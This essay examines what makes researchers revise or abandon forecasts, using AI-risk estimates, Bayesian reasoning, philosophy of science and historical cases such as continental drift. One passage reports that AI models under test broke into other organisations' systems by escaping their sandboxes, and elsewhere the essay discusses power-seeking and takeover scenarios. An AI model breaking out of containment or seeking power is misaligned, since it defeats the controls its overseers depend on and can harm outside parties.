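# What makes leading researchers abandon strongly held forecasts about their field

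## What counts as abandoning a forecast, and how can we tell?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's counterpart to the Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI. All three have since watched the same systems improve. Hinton and Bengio grew alarmed that AI could threaten humanity, but LeCun did not. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as not worried "at all" about AI wiping people out.

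Scientists often split over the same data. Some geologists, physicists and psychologists have dropped theories they had defended for decades, while their colleagues defended them until they died. To explain why, we first have to define a change of mind. This is hard because most public statements about the future are vague, and a person can give up one part of a view and keep the rest.

### Forecasts, revisions and reversals

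A forecast is a claim about what will happen in a field or because of it. It does not need a date or a probability, but without either, later readers have little to check. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

A revision changes the timing or probability of a forecast but leaves the researcher on the same side of the dispute, while a reversal moves the researcher to the other side. Entrenchment means keeping or hardening a position after events that opponents count as evidence against it. The opponents may be wrong about those events, so an entrenched researcher may still be right.

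An AI risk pessimist thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An AI risk optimist thinks the risk is negligible or readily managed, but may still expect AI to become extremely capable. There is no agreed probability that counts as "substantial", so the line between the two groups is unclear.

The forecast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) was revised but not abandoned. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A note added in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. His estimate had at least doubled, but he had already called the risk "disturbingly substantive" at 5%, so he had not changed sides. A person's arguments are usually a better sign of a reversal than their numbers, because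 someone who has reversed their position defends a claim they used to attack.

All of this applies to what researchers say, since nobody can observe a belief directly. A researcher may change their mind but keep quiet because an employer would object. Another may hold the same private view for ten years and state it only after retiring, which looks like a reversal. The private belief may also not be a single number. Carlsmith admits that the central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations were salient. Two honest answers given a month apart could therefore differ by a factor of ten without any change of mind.

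### The parts of an AI risk forecast

A forecast of AI catastrophe combines claims about how capable AI will become, how soon, how well people can control it and how they will respond when things go wrong. Such forecasts can also refer to different catastrophes. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) sorts the usual scenarios into those where a superintelligent AI takes control of people and those where a rogue state or criminal group uses AI as a weapon. Carlsmith's estimate excludes misuse by people and covers only systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. It is the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier claims are true.

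| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | How capable, how soon |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | How people respond |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | How controllable |
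| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How controllable, how people respond |
| This scales until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | How people respond |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement of value |

The product is about 5%. Suppose recent progress convinces someone with these numbers that the first claim is 95% likely. The product rises to only about 7.5%. If they also come to think that safe systems are easier to build than they had feared, and lower the third figure from 40% to 27%, the product returns to about 5%. They have given up most of their doubts about AI's abilities, but an observer who tracks only the final number would see no change. Similarly, an optimist who loses an argument about capabilities, or a pessimist who pushes a timeline back ten years, can keep their overall view without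 being dishonest.

Carlsmith warns against relying on the result of multiplying the claims' probabilities. People find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier claims are true, so they treat the claims as more independent than they are. They also hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the total. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims failed. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

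A single argument can also affect several parts of a forecast at once. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the leading arguments that safe AI is hard to build and that unsafe AI will seek power both appeal to instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to want it. Someone who stopped believing this would have to lower their probability for both claims. Whether instrumental convergence is true is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

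People who agree on the total may have different cruxes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main routes:

- technical plateau, where scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research;
- alignment, where powerful AI has goals that leave people alive;
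- oversight, where people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity perishes only if all four routes fail, so the chance of doom is the product of each route's chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's examples, a pessimist who gives each route a 10% chance of success gets a 66% chance of doom, while a strong optimist who gives each route 90% gets one in ten thousand. Smaller disagreements compound too. At 50% per route the chance of doom is about 6%, and at 70% it is under 1%.

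One of their characters, the "alignment fan", gives the four routes 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which combine to give a forecast of 21.6%. A second person who swaps the figures for technical plateau (10%) and alignment (50%) also gets 21.6%. If a breakthrough then convinces both people that there will be no technical plateau, the alignment fan's forecast rises to 24%, while the forecast of the second person, who had been counting on the plateau, rises to 43%.

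Comparing published figures is even riskier, because forecasters are often answering different questions. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count a loss of human autonomy as doom even if nobody dies. The same person could sincerely answer 5% to the first question and 40% to the second.

### How far evidence should move people

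Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are what a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. With H for the hypothesis, R for its only rival and E for the evidence:

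$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

If evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who starts at 50% moves to odds of 3:1, or 75%. Someone who starts at 1% moves from odds of 1:99 to 3:99, or just under 3%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 72. So continued disagreement after shared evidence does not by itself show that anyone has reasoned badly.

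If the sceptic then sees four more independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, their probability rises from 3% to 8%, then to 21%, 45% and 71%. The early steps would look like stubbornness and the last ones like a sudden conversion, although each piece of evidence was equally strong. The trigger, meaning the event, argument or circumstance that best explains when a person changed position, may therefore be simply what happened to arrive as the probability passed 50%.

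The rule can also be used to infer how strong someone considered the evidence from how far their forecast moved. Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% changed the odds from 1:19 to 1:9, which implies that Carlsmith gave the evidence in between a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Someone who started at 1% and interpreted that year's evidence the same way would have moved to about 2%, a change hardly anyone would have noticed.

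People disagree over the ratio as well as their starting points. ABC News reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. If such break-ins are much more likely in a world where AI is hard to control, they are strong evidence for the pessimists' view. If careless testing would produce them in either world, the ratio is close to 1 and they should barely change anyone's forecast. LeCun takes the second view. He told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them, but that the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

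### Why a failed prediction does not refute a theory by itself

In his reply, LeCun blames an auxiliary assumption, which is an extra assumption needed to draw a prediction from a theory. The view that people can readily control AI implies that no AI will break out of a test only if the test environment is sound. When an AI does break out, either the view or the assumption about the environment must be wrong, or both, and LeCun rejects the assumption.

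The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem early in the twentieth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. If a theory and its auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation, and the observation fails, we can conclude that at least one of them is false, but not which one. Duhem's example was the theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found the reverse by experiment, and many took this to refute the theory. Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough about the theory could have changed some other assumption and built a particle optics that agreed with the result.

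The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, if need be by deciding that they hallucinated the evidence against it. But people normally prefer to change as little as possible, and to change their least central beliefs first, which suggests that a forecast central to a researcher's work will be among the last beliefs they give up.

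Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the theory, and astronomers tried the same repair by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Mercury's orbit was explained only when Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity. It is hard to see how anyone could have told from the logic alone which repair was right.

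Some sociologists of science have concluded that if evidence cannot determine which assumption a scientist gives up, then career interests, political loyalties and the pursuit of influence must determine it. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that although a scientist can logically keep any theory, keeping it is not necessarily as reasonable as dropping it. His reasoning seems right, but only studies of actual scientists can show how often careers and loyalties determine the choice.

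The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish reasonable from unreasonable persistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he saw a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists defend the core by adjusting the belt, and Lakatos thought they were often right to. He judged a programme by the results of these adjustments. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts that rival programmes do not, and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its adjustments only explain away failures after the event, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would sink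 into absolute poverty and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, Marxists explained each failure, but none of their explanations led to a successful new prediction.

The same test applies to both sides of the AI dispute. "The sandboxes were leaky" is a serious scientific reply if its defenders also predict that well-built sandboxes will hold, even against stronger models. When a disaster fails to arrive on time, pessimists can similarly reply that AI is not capable enough yet, which is serious if they predict worse incidents as models improve and security stays the same. Without some such prediction, either reply would fit any outcome. But because a degenerating programme can recover, Lakatos's test cannot be used to set a date after which holding out becomes irrational.

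### How good the evidence about people is

Dated texts are the best evidence of what someone thought at a given time, or at least of what they were willing to say. Carlsmith's report is unusually helpful because it includes both the old estimate and the new one. The note announcing the increase shows when he made it but gives no reason for it.

To bet on a forecast, two people must agree on a definition and a deadline, and whoever is wrong has to pay. Researchers seldom make such bets. A pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction cannot collect unless the optimist pays in advance. Bets are therefore more useful for parts of a forecast, such as what AI will be able to do by a certain year.

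Repeated surveys pick up small revisions that researchers wouldn't bother to announce. But the average answer can shift just because different people replied the second time, even if no individual changed their forecast. A survey that follows the same people is therefore much more useful than one that draws a fresh sample.

Memoirs and interviews are often the only evidence about researchers' motives, but motives are also what they report least reliably. People explain their decisions after they know how things turned out. A story about one decisive experiment is also easier to remember and tell than one about five modest pieces of evidence.

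Journalists also distort the picture, because they report on famous scientists who turn against their own creations but not on colleagues whose estimate moves from 2% to 4%. Within one week of November 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) carried Hinton's warning about "alien beings", and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* carried a warning from Bengio. Counting such articles would overstate how often eminent researchers reverse their views.

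Press reports can also make an estimate sound firmer than it was. According to the summary at the top of Dong's (董) article *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), Hinton put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. But in the article itself, a BBC interviewer asked whether the chance was greater than 10%, and Hinton answered that 10% was not "unreasonable" and that the risk was extremely hard to estimate. Someone who tracked Hinton's views through such summaries could record a revision that never took place.

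Historians write mostly about revolutions that succeeded, so the holdouts in their books nearly always turned out to be wrong. The astronomers who refused to believe in the supposed planet Vulcan were also holdouts, but they were right, and hardly anyone cites them as examples of stubbornness. The outcome of the dispute about AI risk is still unknown, so nobody can yet tell which of the people who have held firm are correct and which are just stubborn.

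## Do eminent scientists change their minds, or do fields wait for them to leave?

The German physicist Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory, doubted that opponents of a new theory often come to accept it. He wrote in his scientific autobiography that a new truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" knowing it. This claim, called Planck's principle, is better known as "science advances one funeral at a time". Nintil's *Age and science* quotes two earlier versions of the idea. Charles Darwin looked to "young and rising naturalists" for a fair hearing of the theory of evolution, and his ally Thomas Huxley proposed strangling men of science on their sixtieth birthday, before they could obstruct progress.

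Planck's principle combines a claim about individuals, that older scientists change their minds less often than younger ones, with a claim about fields, that eminent scientists hold their fields back for as long as they are around. Either can be true without the other. An elderly professor might reject a theory that everyone else in the department has adopted, and an eminent scientist who changes position easily might still deter anyone with a different approach.

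### Are older scientists slower to convert?

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle on British scientists' responses to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859. According to Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Most accepted evolution within the decade, and age made no difference to how quickly these converts did so. But the few who had still not accepted it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the rest.

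Later writers have cited this study both for and against Planck. Hektoen International reports that age had no influence, which is true of the converts but leaves out the holdouts. Others cite the ten-year gap as confirmation, although it describes only a small minority. The two findings are compatible. Among scientists who eventually accepted evolution, older ones did so about as fast as younger ones, but older scientists were somewhat more likely never to accept it.

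Chemistry had a similar dispute in the late eighteenth century. Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning substances combine with oxygen, while most chemists believed they release a substance called phlogiston. The sociologist H. Gilman McCann examined papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger authors took the lead only after 1785, when the theory was already winning. McCann also argued that the British accepted the oxygen theory slowly because their scientific community was aging, and that this slowed its younger members too.

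The first geologists to accept plate tectonics tended to be senior. Until the 1960s most geologists believed that the continents stay where they are, whereas plate tectonics holds that the Earth's crust consists of large plates that slowly move. For a 1988 study, Peter Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists and noted when each began to do research that assumed a moving crust. Up to 1963, those who had switched were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. In 1964 the gap was 23 years. It began to close in 1966, as new evidence from the sea floor and from earthquakes won geologists over, and then it reversed. The exact figures are uncertain because few people switched before 1966, but the early gap is very large and the opposite of what Planck would have predicted.

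Messeri's explanation is that converting becomes less risky over time. While most colleagues regard a theory as heresy, supporting it can damage a career, and a senior scientist with a secure job can better withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, supporting it carries little risk, and conversion depends on how much a person has invested in the old view. Young scientists have invested least. If that is right, age makes conversion easier at first, because older scientists have more job security, and harder later, because they are more committed to the old view. A study that covers only the heretical years will find that older scientists convert sooner than younger ones, a study of the years of mass conversion will find the reverse, and one that combines the two periods may find that age has almost no effect. Diamond's 1980 study of economic historians, who were deciding whether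 to adopt statistical methods and formal economic theory, found that age had only a weak effect.

The studies also define acceptance differently. Hull, Tessner and Diamond used stated opinions, McCann used the theory that chemists worked with, and Messeri used the direction of a person's research. Matthew Nitecki and colleagues surveyed geologists in another 1978 study. A naturalist who agreed that species evolve but doubted natural selection could be a convert by one standard and a holdout by another. All studies of publications also miss people who stopped publishing. If older scientists who disliked the new theory tended to retire or become administrators, those still writing would make their generation look more open-minded than it was.

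Planck's own experience does not fit the principle very well either. He was referring to the reception of his early work on heat, which leading physicists ignored or opposed. Messeri calculated from Planck's account that little more than ten years passed between the first rebuffs and what Planck called universal acceptance. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did much to persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

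### Did Planck underestimate scientists?

In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2014) argues that scientists change their minds quickly when the arguments are good. Newton's theory of light overturned centuries-old beliefs, yet it persuaded many readers when Newton was still little known, and most of the rest within a few years of the fuller version in *Opticks*. Lavoisier met resistance while his oxygen theory was half-finished, but the theory won acceptance within years of its completion. The English chemist Joseph Priestley is famous for stubbornly believing in phlogiston until he died, but Mercier points out that he was an exception. Mercier also thinks that Planck's cynicism can be self-fulfilling. People who expect their opponents never to listen will not ask why they disagree, so they will not answer the real objections, and will then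 take their failure to persuade anyone as proof that the opponents are pigheaded.

A simple calculation supports Mercier on the speed of these changes. If scientific careers last forty years and a field has equal numbers of people at every stage, 2.5% of its members leave each year, and newcomers replace only an eighth of them in five years. The physicist James Trefil estimates that geologists gave up the fixed Earth in less than five years. Deaths and retirements cannot explain a change that fast, so most of the geologists who accepted plate tectonics must have been in the field already, and had either changed their minds or never held a firm view.

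But all of these examples, like most written history of science, concern theories that won. If a field's senior scientists had kept a good theory from ever being accepted, the studies would not include it, because nobody would know it was good. So these examples show that scientists can change their minds en masse, but not how often they do so when they should.

How fast a scientific revolution seems also depends on when one starts counting. By Mercier's account, plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years. But Alfred Wegener had proposed continental drift half a century before geologists agreed that continents move, and they had attacked the idea fiercely in the 1920s. Measured from his proposal, the change took longer than a whole career, and most of his original opponents never had to face the evidence that converted their successors.

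Trefil answers that plate tectonics was a different and better theory. Wegener had no workable explanation for what moved the continents, and some of his claims were false, such as that their average height would increase over time. Mercier similarly defends the scholars who rejected Copernicus, on the grounds that the early version of the theory fitted the data little better than its rivals did. Both defences seem fair as history, but they make Mercier's thesis harder to test. If a theory counts as well supported only once most scientists find it convincing, then scientists will always turn out to have accepted well-supported theories quickly.

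### What happens to a field when its star dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested whether fields wait for eminent scientists to leave. They suspected that these scientists' influence would be easier to find in everyday research than in revolutions, where researchers have too much to lose by resisting a theory that plainly works. Everyday research has no such decisive truth, so a leading figure's views may count for more. The economists therefore studied the life sciences, where researchers had long agreed on the basic framework.

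"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. The timing of a death usually has little to do with how a line of research is going, so changes in the field afterward are probably due to the scientist's absence.

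Azoulay and colleagues next had to define each star's field. Ira Herskowitz, for example, was a yeast biologist who died of cancer in 2003 and had led the work on 12 papers in the preceding five years. For each paper, they used software that searches PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for other articles on similar topics. The software compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords, and ignores who has cited or worked with whom. Each set of articles formed one subfield. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total, with a median of 58 articles per subfield at the time of the star's death.

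For comparison, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by stars of about the same age who had not died. They built subfields around these papers in the same way, which gave them 31,142 controls. Before the deaths, the number of new articles followed much the same path in both groups. They then measured how far the groups diverged afterwards, leaving out the stars' own papers, with this model:

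$$E[y_{it}]=\exp\left(\beta_0+\beta_1 A_{it}+\beta_2 A_{it}T_i+f(\text{age}_{it})+\delta_t+\gamma_i\right)$$

Here *y* is the number of articles in subfield *i* in year *t*. *A* is 1 in the years after the death, or after the matching date for a control, and 0 before. *T* is 1 for subfields that lost their star and 0 for controls. The last three terms allow for the age of the subfield, the calendar year and permanent differences between subfields. The effect of losing the star is β₂, which converts to a percentage change of 100 × (e^β₂ − 1).

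After the star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield (β₂ = −0.232), while everyone else published 8.6% more (β₂ = 0.082). Former collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, so the total rose by about 5%, although an effect of that size could be chance. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, followed the same pattern. The changes kept growing for years.

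The extra articles were unusually good, judged by their citations. The number of non-collaborators' articles among the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. The new authors worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent work from outside it and tended not to cite the star. Most were experienced scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues were surprised that the star's rivals within the subfield did not take over.

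### What had kept outsiders away

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars used their power over grants and journals to keep other people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three had edited journals. To look for other barriers, they divided the subfields in half by various characteristics and measured the rise in outsiders' articles in each half.

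| Characteristic | Change where it was low | Change where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Similarity of the subfield's articles | +22% | +7% |
| Tendency of its authors to collaborate in a clique | +14% | +7% |
| Star's collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

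The last four rows cover only the more cited stars. Outsiders moved in mainly after the deaths of the most accomplished scientists, and less where the star had left behind a close-knit group or well-placed friends. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a star's mere presence deters outsiders, and that loyal collaborators can continue to deter them after the star dies. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. Several of the differences could be due to chance, the −8% is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and subfields with powerful insiders may differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

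A leading scientist can deter others without being hostile. A biologist who expects Herskowitz's laboratory to solve a problem first has good reason to work on something else, even if Herskowitz would have welcomed others working on it. The study cannot distinguish this kind of deterrence from fear of a hostile review.

The study also gives less support to Planck than its title suggests. Azoulay and colleagues counted articles and grants but did not measure what anyone believed, so they cannot tell whether the stars had resisted a better theory or would have changed their minds had they lived. They checked whether the newcomers' articles overturned earlier work and found no radical break. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect was small and uncertain for older stars. If old scientists who cannot learn were the main obstacle, their deaths should have made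 the most difference, so eminence seems to matter a good deal more here than age.

It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new articles replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The biggest gains came in subfields where the star had been losing momentum, which suggests that the outsiders improved those subfields. But Azoulay and colleagues point out that a dominant figure may be useful while a field is young and needs shared methods. They also warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently, such as mathematics, where people often work alone, or particle physics, where huge teams share expensive machines.

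### Do scientists stop keeping up?

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, studied the papers of about 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least twenty years. They found that the average age of the works a researcher cites rises by about one month with each year of their career, from eight years at the start to twelve after four decades. The work a researcher cites most over a lifetime typically came out just before their own first paper. References aged faster for people who had an early success, and more slowly for those who changed institution or topic or worked with younger colleagues.

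These researchers' references aged by only one month a year. If they had kept citing the same papers, their references would have aged by twelve months a year, so although they had favourites, they were clearly still reading and must have replaced most of what they cited.

Cui and colleagues also make the stronger claim that ageing scientists actively defend old ideas against new ones. They used a language model to sort 236 million citations by purpose, and treated those that contrast or compare two pieces of work as critical. The share of papers with at least one such citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a scientist's career, and the targets were younger than the critics more often than chance would predict. But comparisons are often neutral, and a researcher with thirty years of results has more to compare with other people's, so the increase could reflect experience as much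 as hostility.

In May 2026 Cui, Wu and Evans, with Yiling Lin, published a larger version in the journal *Science*, covering 12.5 million scientists. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, they classed a paper as "novel" if it combines older work in new ways, and "disruptive" if later papers cite it without citing the older work it was built on. Older scientists wrote more novel papers and fewer disruptive ones. The team also compared early drafts with published versions and found that older peer reviewers steer authors towards older references. In an interview with Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Evans concludes that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

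The measure of disruption cannot support that conclusion. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, show that a paper can score well with very few citations. The index counts the later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, subtracts those that cite both, and divides by the total, which includes papers that cite only the references. If three papers cite a paper, two of them without citing its references, and no others cite those references, it gets (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, a clearly disruptive score. When they ranked countries using the *Science* team's own data, Iraq and Nigeria came top, with more than half of their papers counted as disruptive, compared with 27% for China. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined the earlier finding about ageing scientists and also concluded that the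 index may mostly capture something other than the ability to produce foundational work.

Another test in the *Science* paper comes closer to Planck's claim. In 1994, US universities lost the power to make professors retire at 70, so more older professors could stay. The team reports that American papers then began to cite older work than British ones. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant in just two years, 1998 and 1999. References had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994. In a second database, they found almost no gap between the two countries, with cited work averaging 10 years old in US papers and 9.9 in UK papers from 1995 to 2024. On this evidence, keeping older professors in their posts did not noticeably slow American science.

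The evidence is firmer that younger scientists choose newer subjects. Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) describes an analysis of more than 20 million biomedical papers in which junior researchers were much more likely than senior ones to work on new topics. But senior researchers did so more often when they were supervising someone younger. The students may bring their supervisors up to date, or supervisors already curious about new topics may take on students to pursue them.

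### Why a field's opinion is a poor guide to its members

A field can change direction without anyone in it changing their mind. In the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, collaborators wrote less and outsiders wrote more, which would happen even if everyone involved kept the same beliefs. Growth can also change a field's direction, without any deaths. If 100 researchers all reject a theory and 150 newcomers who accept it join them, support rises from zero to 60% without anyone changing their mind.

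Geologists, however, converted to plate tectonics in large numbers within a few years, and some of the most senior were among the first. Yet agreement about theory does not remove the advantages of leading scientists. The life scientists in the star study shared the same basic theory throughout, but outsiders still stayed away from the leaders' subfields until those leaders died. A geologist who had accepted plate tectonics could likewise have kept discouraging newcomers from working on a favourite problem.

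So a change in a field's average opinion is weak evidence that any particular member has changed their mind, and a famous holdout's view is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. Age is also a poor predictor of whether a scientist will adopt a new view, since older scientists did so earlier than younger ones in some disputes and later in others. If Messeri is right, better predictors are how respectable the new view has become and what the scientist would lose by adopting it.

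## Which kinds of evidence have converted committed scientists?

In 1959 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson believed that the continents had never moved, but two years later he had changed his mind. The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys knew the same evidence and saw much more before he died in 1989, but he never accepted continental drift. The same evidence can persuade one scientist and not another, so comparing converts with holdouts can show what else has to be true before a result changes someone's mind.

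### Continental drift

Wilson had fiercely opposed continental drift. According to The Tyee (2023), a Canadian news site, he ridiculed its supporters, even though he had seen lava intrusions in northern Canada that pointed to an expanding crust and had met many foreign colleagues who were willing to consider the idea. He also had a rival theory to protect. Between 1949 and 1960, he and Adrian Scheidegger had worked out how continents might grow slowly outwards around ancient, stationary cores.

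During the 1950s, two kinds of evidence built up against that picture. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed. The field's tilt depends on latitude, so geophysicists can estimate how far from the equator a rock originated. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, the latitudes calculated this way roughly agreed with those that Alfred Wegener and Wladimir Köppen had inferred from traces of past climates. Meanwhile, oceanographers were charting the mid-ocean ridges, a chain of undersea mountains that runs around the world.

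Wilson changed his mind in two steps. In 1960 he adopted the theory that the Earth is expanding, and in 1961 he dropped it for sea-floor spreading, an idea the American geologist Harry Hess had proposed the year before. Hess suggested that new ocean floor forms at the ridges and moves away on both sides, and that the continents move with it. Wilson began to take this seriously after reading Robert Dietz's version, partly because, according to the Linda Hall Library, he could not explain the ridges if the continents were fixed. The Tyee describes a sudden insight in Hawaii in 1961, but his adoption of the expanding-Earth theory a year earlier suggests that he was already looking for an alternative to fixed continents.

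The most famous evidence for drift arrived after Wilson had converted. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, combined Hess's idea with the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. Lava that hardens at a ridge records the field's direction at the time. If the sea floor then splits and moves apart, each reversal should leave a magnetic stripe on either side of the ridge, equally far from it. The widths of the stripes should also match the times between reversals, which other geologists were working out from lava on land. Theories with a fixed sea floor gave no reason to expect either pattern.

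Researchers at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York State found the pattern in their own data. In 1965 their ship, the *Eltanin*, towed a magnetometer across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge, and that December they recognised the pattern in one of the crossings, Eltanin-19. Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published four profiles in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge* (1966). The stripes ran parallel to the ridge, were symmetrical about it and fitted the known magnetic reversals of the last 3.4 million years if the sea floor had spread at 4.5 centimetres a year. Spreading at that rate would have produced about 150 kilometres of sea floor in that time, but Malinverno, in a memorial to Pitman, says the symmetry was clear out to nearly 500 kilometres. In an earlier profile that Vine and Wilson had analysed, it was clear to about 100. Malinverno also says that the same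 stripes appeared on ship tracks hundreds of kilometres apart.

Most of the Lamont scientists responded positively to the profile. Xavier Le Pichon, a French geophysicist there, had just argued against sea-floor spreading in his doctoral thesis, but within two years he was calculating how the plates move. In 1966 Pitman and Heirtzler showed the profile to about 100 earth scientists at a two-day symposium in New York, which Science News' *A WWII submarine-hunting device helped prove the theory of plate tectonics* calls a seminal moment. Converts could also use the profile to reconstruct where the continents had been and when they had separated, which is why Pitman called it a "magic key" in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics*. But Maurice Ewing, who had founded the observatory and still ran it, reportedly opposed continental drift until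 he died in 1974.

By 1968, three records of the Earth's magnetic reversals agreed: the ages of lavas on land, the widths of stripes on the sea floor and the depths of layers in sediment cores. Wilson wrote in *A Revolution In Earth Science* that the three "all change in exactly the same ratios" everywhere, so geologists could use one to make precise predictions about the others. A geologist who still believed the continents were fixed would have needed a separate explanation for each record, and another for why they matched.

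Jeffreys thought that none of this could be evidence of drift because of the way rock deforms under pressure. Supporters of drift assumed that hot rock deep in the Earth behaves like a very thick liquid, which keeps flowing as long as something pushes on it. In a statement printed in *XXV. Discussion* in 1965, Jeffreys objected that this assumption led to contradictions, with estimates of the rock's viscosity differing "by factors of millions". He preferred a different law of deformation, which he had fitted to two measurements and then applied to much longer timescales. This law agreed with the other evidence he considered and ruled out continental drift.

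Someone who is convinced that something is impossible can reasonably go on doubting it despite a great deal of evidence that it happened. If they give continental drift one chance in a million, and then see evidence that is a thousand times more probable if drift is real than if it isn't, they should still put the chance at only about one in a thousand. Jeffreys's mistake was being so sure of a law he had extrapolated far beyond the measurements behind it. He was right in the 1920s that Wegener's continents could not plough through solid ocean floor, but Hess's version did not require them to.

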